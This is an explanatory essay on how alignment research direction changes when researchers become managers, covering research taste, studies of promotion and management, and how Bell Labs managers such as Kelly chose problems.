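# How alignment research direction is set when senior researchers become managers

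## What is research direction, and how can a promotion change it?

A team's research direction is the set of problems to which it devotes its people, money and computing power. Research organisations tend to promote scientists who solve problems well, and after promotion many of them choose problems for other people to work on. People have long asked whether such scientists in industrial and government laboratories choose well, and whether the new job slowly changes their judgement, and the same questions now arise in alignment research.

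Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and to detect when they do not. One researcher may train a model to answer "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer. Another may build tests to check whether a model behaves well only when someone is watching, or work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) gathered papers from 35 AI safety labs and groups, including companies such as Anthropic, nonprofits such as Redwood Research, university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute.

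People in the field disagree about which work counts as alignment research. *PSA*, a June 2026 forum post, named only a handful of groups that work directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. One commenter, who also counted research on today's models that may carry over to stronger ones, estimated that "probably a few hundred" people do direct alignment work. A team leader with the narrower view could therefore close projects that a leader with the broader view would expand.

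### Who decides, and what they decide

An individual contributor does research and manages nobody. A research lead decides what a team works on. A people manager handles hiring, feedback, pay and careers. Many organisations give the last two jobs to the same person, but they can be split, so that a scientist chooses the team's problems while a colleague conducts the performance reviews. A programme manager is a technical expert on a fixed term who designs a research programme and chooses whom to fund, without doing the research. The role is best known from the US defence research agency DARPA.

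A research direction usually builds up from smaller decisions rather than a single announcement. Suppose nine people at an AI company study whether models hide information from their users.

The lead has one vacancy and chooses between a theorist and an engineer who builds monitoring tools. The lead hires the engineer, and a year later the team has three monitoring projects and no theory. Real teams make the same kind of choice. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Wiblin in December 2025 that his team increasingly needed people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it", and had less need for people who look for the ideal method and write a paper about it.

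Next, two members of the imaginary team each propose a project. One wants to test whether models conceal mistakes in code they have written, and the other wants to test whether models flatter users about their health. The lead approves the first. This choice is a simple example of problem selection, which means deciding whether to start, continue or stop work on a particular research question.

The lead also decides how to divide the team's computing power. For example, the lead might give most of a month's allowance to one large training run while three smaller experiments wait. Somebody more senior has already fixed the size of that allowance. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company in which safety research, the development of stronger models and paying customers all compete for the same chips, and quotes Anthropic's description of its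 computing power as "a single, fungible pool". Companies sometimes commit a share in advance. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had then secured to aligning superintelligent systems, over four years. Such a pledge determines how much a lead has to divide, but the lead still chooses which experiments get it.

Five months into a project, a detector for hidden information works on small practice models but fails on the company's current one. The lead ends the project and moves its two researchers elsewhere. A different lead might have given it another six months.

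Finally, the team learns that a popular monitoring method misses most concealed errors. The lead can keep the finding inside the company or publish it, which would steer other groups away from the method. In the discussion under *PSA*, one commenter regretted that people who make commercial models more honest learn a lot about supervising AI and do not publish it. A habit of not publishing also affects which problems researchers choose, since those who want a public record will look for questions they can write up.

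### Research taste

All these decisions come before anyone knows the results. Researchers call the judgement behind these decisions research taste, the ability to tell which problems and approaches are likely to yield useful results. *Research Taste* (2025), an Alignment Forum entry by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah describes it roughly as the ability to choose good problems. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he distinguishes taste from technique, the skill of training models and writing programs, and says taste is probably harder to develop.

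In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used the word more widely, to include choosing a direction within a project and designing a single experiment. The wider meaning matters for promotions because a new manager may still choose projects every week but no longer design any experiments.

On both accounts, people learn taste by making a prediction, seeing what happens and adjusting. Nanda compares this to training a neural network, since the intuitions start out poor and improve with data. But the data can arrive slowly. Nanda estimates that a researcher finds out within minutes or hours whether code works, within days or weeks whether an experiment was well designed, and only after months whether a whole project was a good idea. Olah thinks researchers get clear feedback on their choice of project only a few times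 a year, so he proposes quicker substitutes. Researchers can list their ideas, ask a respected mentor to score each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements. They can also watch what happens when someone else tries an idea they have had, and compare the outcome with what they expected.

The mentor exercise helps only as far as the mentor's taste is good. A mentor's score is also a prediction, and learning to match it brings a junior researcher closer to that mentor's taste. Olah printed an objection to the exercise from the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who wrote that most of the errors in his own research came from heeding the criticisms of mentors he respected. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be around to tell the story.

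*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports a narrow test of expert taste. Twenty-five researchers in language processing judged which of two ideas from published papers had done better on a set of benchmarks. The 45 pairs covered five topics, including alignment, and five people judged each pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Counting only the best performer on each topic raised the figure to 60%, but that figure is inflated because those people were chosen by their scores on the same test. A language model that the team had trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could look up older papers, scored 64.4%.

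These numbers should not carry too much weight. With 45 pairs, luck alone can easily move a score by seven or eight percentage points. Both ideas in each pair had also appeared in a paper, so the test contained few of the hopeless ideas that an experienced researcher would quickly discard. And it covered only which method would win, whereas a research lead must also judge whether the problem is worth solving. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about treating seniority as proof of foresight. It also fits the account of taste as something learned from outcomes, since the model performed at chance before it was trained on past results.

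### Four ways a promotion can change direction

The most obvious change is that a new manager spends time on meetings, reviews and recruitment that used to go into experiments, and so learns less first-hand. Olah lists a lack of "research intimacy" among the ways taste fails, and writes that nobody can have taste in a vacuum. That warning is about people who look for the perfect problem before doing any hands-on work, so applying it to veterans who have stopped is an inference. Veterans have years of experience to draw on, and how fast it becomes outdated presumably depends on how fast the field moves.

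Managers see more projects, which can offset some of the loss. Nanda takes on about eight trainees at a time through a mentoring programme called MATS, puts them in pairs, and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. In six hours a week, Nanda can therefore follow four projects, each of which will succeed or fail within months. A researcher working full time on one problem gets far fewer outcomes to learn from. If research taste improves with the number of predictions a person can check, some managers could develop it faster than they did when they were doing the research themselves.

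However, they learn about those projects second-hand. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he often does not read the trainees' code and just hopes it is not full of bugs. The person who ran an experiment knows which runs looked odd, which setting had to be just right and which plot was left out of the slides. The manager gets a summary, usually from someone who would like the project to continue, and even an honest summary can omit an anomaly that should have changed the plan. This may affect a manager's choices between projects less than decisions about what to try next within one, which depend more on detail.

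A promotion also changes incentives. An individual contributor can pursue a question because it is interesting, but a manager inside a company has to secure staff and computing power and get results into use. Shah told Wiblin that a model such as Google's Gemini must satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed and the ability to work in many languages, and that a change meant to improve safety can interfere with others that nobody had thought of. The company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. A lead working under that limit will probably come to prefer problems whose solutions the company can adopt. There is a good case for this preference, since a safety method has to be deployed to protect anyone. But questions with no present use may lose the one person senior enough to defend them.

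The same pressure also affects the people a researcher supervises. Olah describes PhD students who reshape their interests to suit an advisor and end up with ideas built for compromise instead of quality. An advisor can cause this without demanding it, just by visibly lacking enthusiasm. A newly promoted lead can cause the same behaviour without noticing, and then take the agreeable proposals as confirmation that the direction is right.

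The largest difference is scale, because one person's judgement now steers many people's work. Nanda gives this as a reason to manage, since making 10 or 20 other researchers better adds up to more than one person's own output. Scale also concentrates the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that any single judgement about a direction has a 60% chance of being right. If eight researchers choose separately and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all eight are wrong is about 1 in 1,500. If one lead chooses a single direction for all eight, that chance is 40%. In both cases, an average of 4.8 people work on a good direction. A lead with better taste than the team raises that average, and coordinated work can achieve things that eight separate projects cannot. Whether these gains justify the concentrated risk depends on how much better the lead's taste is and whether the lead spreads the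 team over several directions. A lead's change of mind can also do harm or good on a scale that a colleague's cannot. Nanda, for example, told 80,000 Hours about giving up the hope of understanding models completely.

Evidence from the field suggests that it matters a good deal who decides. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Researchers who had scored the same two proposals agreed on which they preferred 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Afterwards, agreement with people outside the discussion was 68% for judgements held with strong confidence, but 49% across all judgements, no higher than before.

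Agreement is not the same as accuracy, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. Some of the disagreement may also be noise, since the same researcher might score a proposal differently a week later. Even so, when a team acts on one person's opinion, close decisions would have gone differently under a different lead, or possibly under the same lead on a different day.

### Why comparing managers with non-managers is not enough

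Comparing researchers who became managers with those who did not would not show what promotion does, because the two groups differed before anyone was promoted. Organisations pick people for their record, their confidence or their willingness to do the job, and people also choose whether to seek it. Nanda finds supervising fun and observes that many researchers do it grudgingly. If those who enjoy it go on to lead good teams, their enjoyment may explain the success just as well as any effect of the promotion.

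Comparing managers with non-managers can give a badly misleading picture of how promotion affects research judgement. In an invented example, a laboratory promotes ten of its hundred researchers. Before the promotion, 60% of the problems those ten chose had paid off, compared with 40% for everyone else. Afterwards, their rate falls to 50% while the others stay at 40%. The ten have got worse, but they still do better than the non-managers, so a reader who compares only the two groups after the promotion might conclude that managing improves judgement.

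Following the same people over time would show that drop, but not all of it would be due to promotion. Laboratories promote people after good years, and good years are partly luck, so some of the fall from six to five would have happened anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A new manager will also usually write fewer papers, but that reflects how they spend their time and is little evidence of whether the team is working on better problems.

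Unplanned promotions are better evidence of what a promotion changes. Nanda joined Google DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher and took over the team because its lead stepped down a few months later. The vacancy had nothing to do with how Nanda's research was going, although the choice of who filled it may have. Comparing what many teams worked on before and after such vacancies would come much closer to measuring the effect of changing managers, which is why studies of teams that switch managers are more informative than comparisons of job titles. No known study has done this for research taste in alignment teams, so any conclusion about them must rely on evidence from other kinds of laboratory.

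## Do strong researchers make better research managers?

Laboratories often choose research leads from among their strongest researchers, which can backfire if running a team takes different skills from doing research. There is good evidence on both sides. Across 131 American companies, the best salespeople tended to make worse sales managers. But in a global manufacturing firm, workers produced about twice as many patented inventions after an experienced inventor took over their team.

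### Promoting the best performer

The Peter Principle is the idea that organisations promote people into jobs they do badly. It is named after a satirical 1969 book by Peter and Hull, who wrote that every employee in a hierarchy "tends to rise to his level of incompetence". Economists now use a narrower definition, in which firms promote whoever is best at the current job over people who would manage better. This need not be a mistake, because the prospect of promotion motivates other employees, and a firm may accept somewhat worse managers for the sake of that motivation.

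Benson, Li and Shue (2019) tested the idea in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*. They used data on 38,843 sales workers at 131 US firms between 2005 and 2011, from a company whose software tracks sales and calculates pay. The firms promoted 1,553 of these workers to management.

It is hard to measure how good a manager is, because a mediocre manager with an excellent team will have excellent figures. Benson and colleagues therefore used workers who had served under more than one manager. If people consistently sell more under one manager than they do under others, that manager gets the credit. The model behind this is:

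log(1 + worker's sales) = worker effect + manager effect + firm-and-month effect + experience + noise

The worker effect accounts for how good each salesperson is, and the firm-and-month effect accounts for how well the whole company was doing at the time. The remaining manager effect is called the manager's value added. Moving from a middling manager to one at the 75th percentile appears to multiply a worker's sales by 2.3, but the measure is rough, and noise may inflate such differences.

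The firms favoured top sellers. When a worker's sales doubled relative to colleagues, the chance of promotion rose by about a third. But among the new managers, a doubling of earlier sales was associated with a fall of about 6% in each subordinate's sales. That estimate is only borderline significant, but it is slightly larger and clearer for managers who took over a team they had never belonged to, so a lucky streak in the manager's old team is unlikely to explain it.

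This gap alone does not prove that firms hold top sellers to a lower standard. Firms usually promote a weak seller only if somebody has noticed a talent for managing, so the weak sellers who become managers are unusual. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at borderline managers, who were promoted when their firm happened to be promoting many workers and would probably have missed out in another month. If firms held everyone to the same standard, borderline managers should be about equally good whatever their sales record. But those from the bottom third of sellers managed much better than those from the top third, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

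"Promotions and the Peter Principle" estimates that subordinates would have sold about 30% more if firms had always promoted the team member most likely to manage well. Even a random teammate would have done slightly better than the person the firm chose. These figures probably overstate the gain, because they assume that nobody works less hard once high sales stop leading to promotion. Workers who had outsold a newly promoted teammate were about 23 percentage points less likely to still be at the firm a year later. A laboratory that promotes a better organiser over its star researcher might therefore lose that researcher.

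Promotions can also pick out good managers. Minni (2024) followed 200,000 office workers and 30,000 managers at a multinational company over ten years, and classed the fastest-promoted 30% of managers as good. Seven years after a good manager took over, workers earned 30% more and did better on objective measures of performance. The managers achieved this by moving people into jobs that suited them. Their fast promotion may reflect a talent for management that the company had already seen, so this finding is compatible with the one about sales. A research lead might do something similar by matching researchers to problems.

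### How far does sales resemble research?

Benson and colleagues suggest that the Peter Principle may also apply to science and engineering, and the comparison with sales partly holds. Researchers, like salespeople, have an individual record that their employer can see, and that record does not measure the coaching and planning needed to lead a team.

In the sales data, workers who had shared credit with more colleagues also tended to become better managers. Those who always worked alone tended to become worse ones, yet firms were more likely to promote them. The paper describes these results as suggestive, and the link between collaboration and good management is not statistically significant in the borderline cases. An alignment organisation could still ask how much a candidate has improved other people's projects, although nobody has shown that this predicts good leadership there.

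But the jobs differ a lot in how much managers use their old skills. Sales managers mostly don't sell, partly because they would be competing with the people they assign customers to, so a star's skill at closing deals goes largely unused after the promotion. A research manager can use technical skill every week, for instance by spotting the flaw in an experiment or working out an invention with a subordinate.

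Research taste also matters. A salesperson usually gets a territory or a set of products and tries to sell as much as possible. Researchers often have some say in what they work on, and choosing problems for a team draws on the same judgement. The nearest equivalent in a sales firm would be choosing which products to offer or where to spend money. Benson and colleagues acknowledge that former top sellers may have been better at these things, but they had no data on it. Their result is strong evidence about getting more out of subordinates, but it provides very little evidence about deciding what the subordinates should do.

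### What happens when an inventor takes over

*Managing Innovation in Firms* (Haegele, Manelici and colleagues, 2026) studies research managers more directly. It uses a global manufacturing firm's records, which track workers' ideas from invention to patent to commercial use. Because the firm might give inventors its best teams to manage, the paper examines what happened when a team's manager changed.

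Such changes, like the vacancy that Nanda filled, are useful when they have little to do with how the work is going. In *Talent Hoarding in Organizations* (2022), Haegele describes a firm where managers must work in several parts of the business before they can become executives. They move at irregular intervals that workers cannot easily predict. Economists call such a switch quasi-random because it is close to luck from the team's point of view.

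To see how the comparison works, suppose two teams each produce two patents a year under managers who have never invented anything. Both managers leave in the same year. An experienced inventor takes over team A, and another non-inventor takes over team B. Four years later, team A produces four patents a year and team B produces two and a half. Team B's gain of half a patent a year is roughly what team A would have gained anyway, through the firm's general growth or the novelty of a new boss, so the inventor gets credit for the other one and a half patents a year. This works only if the teams had similar trends in patent output before the switch, which their earlier records can help to show.

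If the most ambitious people leave when their manager does, the new manager also inherits a different team. At the firm in *Talent Hoarding in Organizations*, managers started telling their teams about their own departure up to three quarters in advance, and workers responded by applying for other jobs. The application rate nearly doubled in the quarter of the switch, from 2.7% to 5%. Haegele and colleagues therefore examine whether people dropping out of the data could distort their results.

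In one study, replacing an average manager, who had no invention experience, with a highly experienced inventor roughly doubled workers' production of patented inventions within four years. Other patents also cited the teams' work more, and more of their inventions reached commercial use, so the teams were not just patenting trivial ideas.

The paper attributes this mainly to teaching. Experienced managers worked closely with their subordinates and passed on know-how, especially in areas far from what the subordinates already knew. Afterwards, the subordinates were better able to invent without these managers. The experienced managers also made it easier for people to experiment and develop ideas.

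The study covers one firm, and although the switches were close to random, managers' invention experience was not. Managers who have invented things may also have better technical training or more useful contacts, and the estimate includes the effects of those differences. This matters less for a laboratory choosing between two candidates, because it gets the training and contacts along with the experience. It matters more for a laboratory that wants to improve its existing managers by having them return to research for a year, because the study cannot show that the experience alone would help.

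The findings from sales and manufacturing conflict less than they first appear to, because the studies compared different groups. Benson and colleagues compared better and worse sellers, all of whom had done the job. Haegele and colleagues compared managers who had invented a lot with managers who had never invented anything. Both results would make sense if a team gains a lot from a manager who knows the work and little more from one who was the best at it. An alignment team choosing a lead will usually have several candidates with research experience, so its choice looks more like the one in the sales study, even though the work is closer to inventing.

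### Research strength or agreement with the boss

*Do Managers Matter?* (Choudhury, Khanna and Makridis, 2019) describes how new research managers changed what laboratories produced, though perhaps not because they were better researchers. India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research runs 42 public laboratories with about 12,500 scientific and technical staff. Raghunath Mashelkar became its director general in 1994 and wanted the laboratories to patent their inventions and license them to multinational companies. A committee under him decided that scientists and other staff would share 40% of the licensing revenue.

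Many laboratory directors disliked the plan and feared that their institutions would become "labs on rent" for foreign companies. Directors had to approve equipment purchases, so they could hold back scientists who wanted to take part. Mashelkar could replace a director only when the director's six-year term ended or the director turned 60, so when a laboratory got a new director had little to do with how its research was going.

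Mashelkar appointed new directors at 36 of the laboratories. Choudhury and colleagues estimate that a new director raised foreign patent filings by 58% and licensing revenue by 75%. Individual scientists published about 11% more articles. Their citations rose by an estimated 22%, but this could be due to chance.

The patent figure is based on filings one year after the director's arrival. Counting filings a year later lowers the estimate to 32%, and it is no longer statistically significant. A separate year-by-year analysis still finds filings 37% higher in the fourth year.

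The new directors were also more accomplished researchers, with an average of 112 publications compared with 66 for the old ones, although the second average comes from only nine people. The study attributes the laboratories' improvement to the new directors' agreement with Mashelkar, who appointed only people who shared the new aims, rather than to their research ability. Because the new directors had both stronger records and the same aims as Mashelkar, the data cannot fully separate the two explanations. There was no further jump when laboratories later changed directors a second time. This fits the study's explanation, because the first change had already removed the main obstacle. It would also fit the explanation based on research ability if the first and second new directors were equally good researchers.

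Some of the increase may have come from work that already existed. One scientist said the change of leadership "immediately unlocked" possible patents that were "sitting on the bench". In such cases, the new director only had to let a blocked project go ahead, which takes no special talent for research. Likewise, if an AI company appointed an alignment lead who shared its priorities, more of the team's work might reach its products even if the lead's research taste was no better than the predecessor's. That is an inference from the Indian case, but it is a reason not to treat a jump in output after a new appointment as proof of good judgement.

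### What a strong record predicts

Goodall (2009), in *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities*, compared the research records of 157 vice chancellors with the later performance of the 55 British universities they ran. Goodall counted citations to each leader's work and adjusted for discipline, since a highly cited molecular biologist may have ten times as many citations as a highly cited social scientist. The measure of a university's performance was the number of its departments that received the top grades when expert panels assessed British research in 1992, 1996 and 2001.

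The ten universities that gained the most top-rated departments over those nine years had leaders with an average citation score of 9.6, compared with 3.1 at the ten that gained the fewest. Across all the universities, a leader's score that was ten points higher went with a gain of about 2.4 more top-rated departments. Goodall found no clear relationship for 1996 to 2001 alone, and suggests that leaders may need more than five years to change a university. That is plausible, but there was a relationship over the shorter period from 1992 to 1996.

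Improving universities might also attract distinguished scholars as leaders. Goodall tested for this and found that a university's results in 1992 did not significantly predict how highly cited its leader was in 2001. This makes reverse causation less likely but does not rule it out, since the people appointing a leader may know that a university is improving before its grades show it.

In interviews, 26 university heads in Britain and the United States explained why accomplished scholars might make better leaders. They said that such scholars command respect, understand the work and set a high standard, and that appointing one shows staff and potential recruits that research matters. Several British heads said they influenced research results through appointments and promotions. University heads do not usually choose an academic's next research question, so any effect they have on research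 direction probably comes through whom they appoint and promote.

Department heads are closer to the research. *Leadership and the Research Productivity of University Departments* (Goodall, McDowell and Singell, 2015) followed 169 heads of 58 American economics departments. It measured each department's output by its share of articles in 11 leading journals, weighted by journal. An increase of one standard deviation in the head's citations (about 2,900) was associated with a later improvement of about half a standard deviation in the department's output. The benefit levelled off among the most cited heads. The number of papers the head had published did not predict improvement.

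This contrast may mean that research taste carries over into management better than productivity does, since citations partly reflect whether other researchers found a question worth pursuing, while a long list of papers can come from steady work on questions few people care about. Another possible explanation is that famous heads find it easier to recruit good economists. There was also weak evidence that departments did better under heads whose best-known work was more recent, as one would expect if a manager's knowledge goes out of date.

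Goodall and colleagues urge "extreme caution" about reading their results as cause and effect. Another reason for caution is that they counted citations in 2012, so the totals include citations from after many of the heads took office.

Research on laboratory supervisors goes back much further. In 1956, Pelz published a study of social factors and performance in a research organisation, and in 1966 Pelz and Andrews followed it with the book *Scientists in Organizations*. A year later, Andrews and Farris published a study of supervision and innovation in scientific teams, which Goodall and colleagues count among several early studies of whether leaders need the same technical expertise as their staff. A later review of this research concluded that people who share researchers' skills are the best judges of their ideas. But the early studies compared teams at a single point in time, so where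 good teams had skilled supervisors, the studies could not show whether the supervisors had improved the teams or the organisation had given its best teams to its best supervisors.

Other early work looked at how supervisors and scientists got along. *Attraction, Autonomy, and Reciprocity in the Scientist–Supervisor Relationship* reports that recognising each other's research ability drew the two together and helped both keep their independence. *The Management of Scientific Manpower* cites research that favours frequent discussion with scientists over close direction or complete freedom. Research experience may make those discussions easier for a supervisor, but a supervisor who has it can still talk too little or direct too much.

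Farris later found a smaller role for technical skill. Cordero, Farris and DiTomaso (2002), in *The technical supervisor as captain and catalyst*, studied 2,172 technical professionals. Technical skill helped supervisors act as catalysts, roughly people who stimulate the work of others, but skill with people and administration helped more. Technical skill was only marginally useful to supervisors who acted as captains. However, the study concerns how supervisors behave, and a supervisor who stimulates others well could still point them at a poor problem.

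*Supervisors in R & D laboratories*, by the same three authors, found that a supervisor's technical and people skills made less difference to subordinates' performance when the work environment was already stimulating. This fits the finding that inventors taught workers most in areas far from the workers' own expertise. So a senior alignment researcher might help a team of newcomers more than a group of experienced colleagues who already challenge one another, although nobody has tested this.

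### More output or better problems?

None of these studies recorded what happened to the ideas that managers turned down, which makes it hard to know how well the managers chose. Suppose two managers each receive ten proposals and approve five. The first picks the five best but gives the team little help. The second picks badly but teaches so well that the team gets results from weaker ideas. If each team ends up with three patents, the managers look identical by patent count, although only the first has good research taste. To tell them apart, someone would have to try the rejected proposals too, or at least have independent experts rate all ten before the work began.

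Most of the evidence from the manufacturing firm concerns teaching. Workers learned from experienced inventors and could later invent without them, which is a large benefit even if the managers were no better than anyone else at choosing problems. The choice of problems may also have improved, since the managers encouraged experiments and helped people develop ideas. The doubling in patents combines all of these effects, so it doesn't measure the quality of the managers' judgement alone.

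The Indian laboratories did change direction, but the main measures of success were the new director general's own goals. The old directors thought that working for multinationals was the wrong aim for public laboratories. Higher licensing revenue shows that the laboratories got better at doing what Mashelkar wanted, but it cannot show that the old directors were mistaken. The rise in publications is some evidence that other research did not suffer, though the paper acknowledges that publications might have risen further without the focus on commercial work.

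Citations and expert ratings come closer to measuring whether a problem was worth solving, because they reflect what other researchers think deserves attention. They also favour questions that many people already care about, so a manager who backs an important but unfashionable problem may look less successful for years than one who follows the field.

The evidence gives reasonable support for appointing alignment team leads who have done research themselves, mainly because they can teach. It gives much less support for always choosing the strongest researcher over a solid one who is better at helping colleagues. The best evidence here that the strongest researcher would choose better problems for other people is the finding about economists' citations, which has other plausible explanations. Records of the projects that particular managers started, protected and stopped would be better evidence.

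## How did scientists who became managers choose problems at Bell Labs?

Bell Labs was the research and development arm of AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, from 1925 to 1984. Its staff invented the transistor and founded information theory, and most of its managers had started out as scientists or engineers. These managers mainly chose fields and people, and let researchers find their own questions within a field. Mervin Kelly stopped doing research himself to direct the research of others, and steered the laboratory towards the transistor. Clinton Davisson avoided management and won a Nobel Prize. William Shockley competed with members of the group he led, and as a result the laboratory lost one of its best physicists.

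### How the telephone system supplied problems

Many problems came from things the telephone network could not yet do. In 1907, AT&T's president decided to build a line from New York to San Francisco, but voices faded over long distances and nobody had a good enough amplifier. As Hoddeson (1977) recounts in *The roots of solid-state research at Bell Labs*, the engineer Frank Jewett asked the physicist Robert Millikan for one or more of his best doctoral students. Millikan sent Harold Arnold, who improved the vacuum tube, a glass device that amplifies a signal by controlling a stream of electrons. The line opened in 1915. Jewett later became the first president of Bell Labs and Arnold its first director of research. The company apparently had an unwritten policy of choosing research directors from among its own scientists, who understood why researchers needed room to speculate.

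Kelly, who became president in 1951, divided the technical work into three parts, according to *Mervin Joe Kelly* (Pierce, 1975), a memoir by an engineer who worked under him. One part, research and the first attempts to turn a discovery into a device, had no schedule. Another, the development of specific equipment, had a strict one. The third, systems engineering, connected the two and employed about 10% of the scientific and technical staff. Systems engineers decided which new systems were worth building, what each should achieve and cost, and what technical plan to follow. Kelly recruited them from research, development and telephone operations so that together they understood all three.

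The systems engineers' study of the Nike anti-aircraft missile is an example of how this process could produce a research problem. They concluded that existing knowledge was enough for the whole system except for one area of radar. The project started only after researchers had filled that gap. Kelly knew of other large military projects that had mixed research with development, probably to save time, and believed they had lost time instead.

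Other problems were duller and easier to miss. *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?*, an essay on the laboratory's methods, gives the hypothetical example of a systems engineer who notices that AT&T is spending a lot to maintain telephone wire in certain climates and alerts the metallurgists. Researchers might never see such a problem, because the cost is in another department's budget. The savings could be very large. One executive, a former chemist, liked to point out that a new plastic covering for telephone cables had saved more than the laboratory's research budget for the decade in which its chemists developed it.

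However, Kelly did not set up the systems engineering department until 1948, the year after the transistor was invented. AT&T had done similar studies long before then, but researchers also learned what the company needed in less formal ways. According to the same essay, they were free to choose their projects but could not refuse a request for help from an engineer or another researcher. These requests often gave them ideas for their own research.

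When Pierce was new to Bell Labs in 1936, his managers told him to research vacuum tubes and then left him alone, which he later called "close to cruel and unusual punishment". He found useful problems by talking to colleagues who needed better tubes. He guessed that for every researcher who needs more freedom, ten need more guidance.

Managers also limited which problems researchers could pursue. In 1932, Karl Jansky was looking for the sources of static in transatlantic radio calls and discovered that some of it came from space. The discovery began radio astronomy, but Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* reports that management barred him from pursuing it because it had nothing to do with telephones. The same article quotes a 1954 *Business Week* report that the researchers' freedom was partly "illusory", because the laboratory picked people who would want to do what it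 needed anyway. If so, managers set much of the research direction through hiring and had less need to give orders.

### Kelly and the turn to solid-state physics

Kelly had worked as Millikan's assistant at the University of Chicago and planned an academic research career, but Jewett offered him a job during the First World War. He spent about ten years as a physicist and then ran vacuum-tube development from 1928 to 1934. His group extended the life of telephone amplifier tubes from 1,000 hours to 80,000. After two years in charge of a wider area of development, he became director of research in 1936.

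Kelly was not an obvious choice to succeed Oliver Buckley as director of research. According to Pierce, people said that Arnold had long kept him in a junior administrative post because Arnold distrusted his judgement. Kelly also had a fierce temper. Buckley reportedly said that the managers placed directly under Kelly were people who could withstand his personality and protect everyone below them.

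As director, Kelly began hiring young physicists who knew the new quantum theory of solids. He wanted to replace the vacuum tube with a device made from a semiconductor, a material such as silicon that conducts electricity better than glass but worse than a metal. Solid-state physics was then a small field, and few companies wanted to hire physicists of any kind.

Accounts differ on when and why Kelly came to favour solid-state physics. PBS's *Mervin Kelly* (1999) reports that he dismissed the field at first because of his background in tubes, and began to change his mind in the late 1930s, after the company had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on improving tubes with almost no progress. That timing is hard to reconcile with other evidence. In 1936, Kelly hired Shockley, who had trained in solid-state theory. Hoddeson writes that by the mid-1930s Kelly was already talking about a team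 of physicists, chemists and metallurgists to study solids, and mentions reports that he had been interested in a solid amplifier since the early 1930s.

The tube research was hardly a failure, since it increased a tube's life eightyfold. Perhaps the big improvements came early and later spending achieved much less. Kelly also did not drop tubes when he became director, as shown by Shockley's first work at Bell Labs, which was on tubes. Kelly's interest in alternatives probably grew over several years while he continued to support tube research.

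His experience with tubes probably gave him a reason to keep improving a device he knew well, but he also learned from it that tubes were large, fragile, noisy and expensive. He knew from the telephone business that mechanical switches in the exchanges cost a lot to maintain, and he hoped that semiconductor switches with no moving parts would replace them.

Kelly also knew how little anyone understood about semiconductors. For some devices, engineers used copper from one mine. "It made the best," he wrote. "We did not know why." This ignorance was a strong argument for basic research, since nobody could systematically improve a device without knowing why it worked.

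Kelly did not come up with all of this alone. The laboratory's physicists Joseph Becker and Walter Brattain were already studying the electrical behaviour of copper oxide, and one colleague recalled that Buckley had wanted a solid-state team before Kelly did. Someone else in Kelly's position might therefore have moved in the same direction, perhaps more slowly. Timing may also have helped. The laboratory had cut its working week to four days during the Depression and returned to five in 1936, which suggests that Kelly took over just as money became easier to find.

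By 1938, Kelly had set up a small group, including Shockley, whose members could choose their own problems. One of them, Foster Nix, remembered being told, "You do whatever you please." In 1940, Kelly warned his superiors that this kind of work would not bring immediate results but might prove very important.

In the same year, Russell Ohl, who worked outside the group at the laboratory's radio branch, found that a piece of silicon produced a surprisingly large voltage when light fell on it. Kelly asked Becker and Brattain to his office to explain the effect. They couldn't, and Brattain wondered whether somebody was playing a joke on him. Kelly recognised that the effect might lead to a solid amplifier. His wider view as a manager helped him connect a finding by radio engineers with a question that physicists in another building had been working on for years.

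Kelly tried not to rely on summaries. After he retired, he advised IBM, where an executive described him visiting laboratories and talking to people at the bench, as he had at Bell Labs. Pierce writes that Kelly could remember everything about a piece of work a year after hearing it explained.

But Kelly could also be confidently wrong about technical questions. Estill Green, who ran systems engineering, learned not to oppose him in a meeting. Green would wait until the next morning and mention some aspects Kelly might not have known about, and Kelly would usually change his position at least a little. Green could do this as a vice president who saw Kelly regularly, but a junior researcher with the same doubts had no such opportunity.

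The transistor's success strengthened Kelly's preferences. Pierce recalls that for years afterwards, nothing at Bell Labs "was any good" unless it was solid-state. Kelly remained at or near the top until 1959, 23 years after he became director of research, whereas DARPA appoints its programme managers for fixed terms. His long tenure let him support solid-state physics for the decade it needed, but it also meant that his preferences kept influencing research until he left.

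### Davisson stays in the laboratory

Davisson came to the company in 1917, on leave from a university where teaching had left him time to finish only one piece of research to his own satisfaction in six years. His managers put him to work on vacuum tubes for the military. *Clinton Joseph Davisson* (Kelly, 1962) describes this as partly an engineering role, for which Davisson "had little appetite" because the war forced people to accept partial answers and he wanted complete ones. Colleagues still brought him their hardest physics problems, and he often kept thinking about them and returned later with better answers.

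Davisson stayed after the war because the company assured him he could do basic research. The laboratory grew quickly over the next decade, and nearly all the scientists who had arrived around the time of the war moved into management. Davisson did not want to, so Arnold made a position for him as a researcher, which was very rare in an industrial laboratory at the time.

Davisson delegated most of the laboratory work to one or two young physicists and a few technicians. He often joined in the observations, and he took a leading part in designing the apparatus and planning the experiments. New managers often lose their part in planning experiments.

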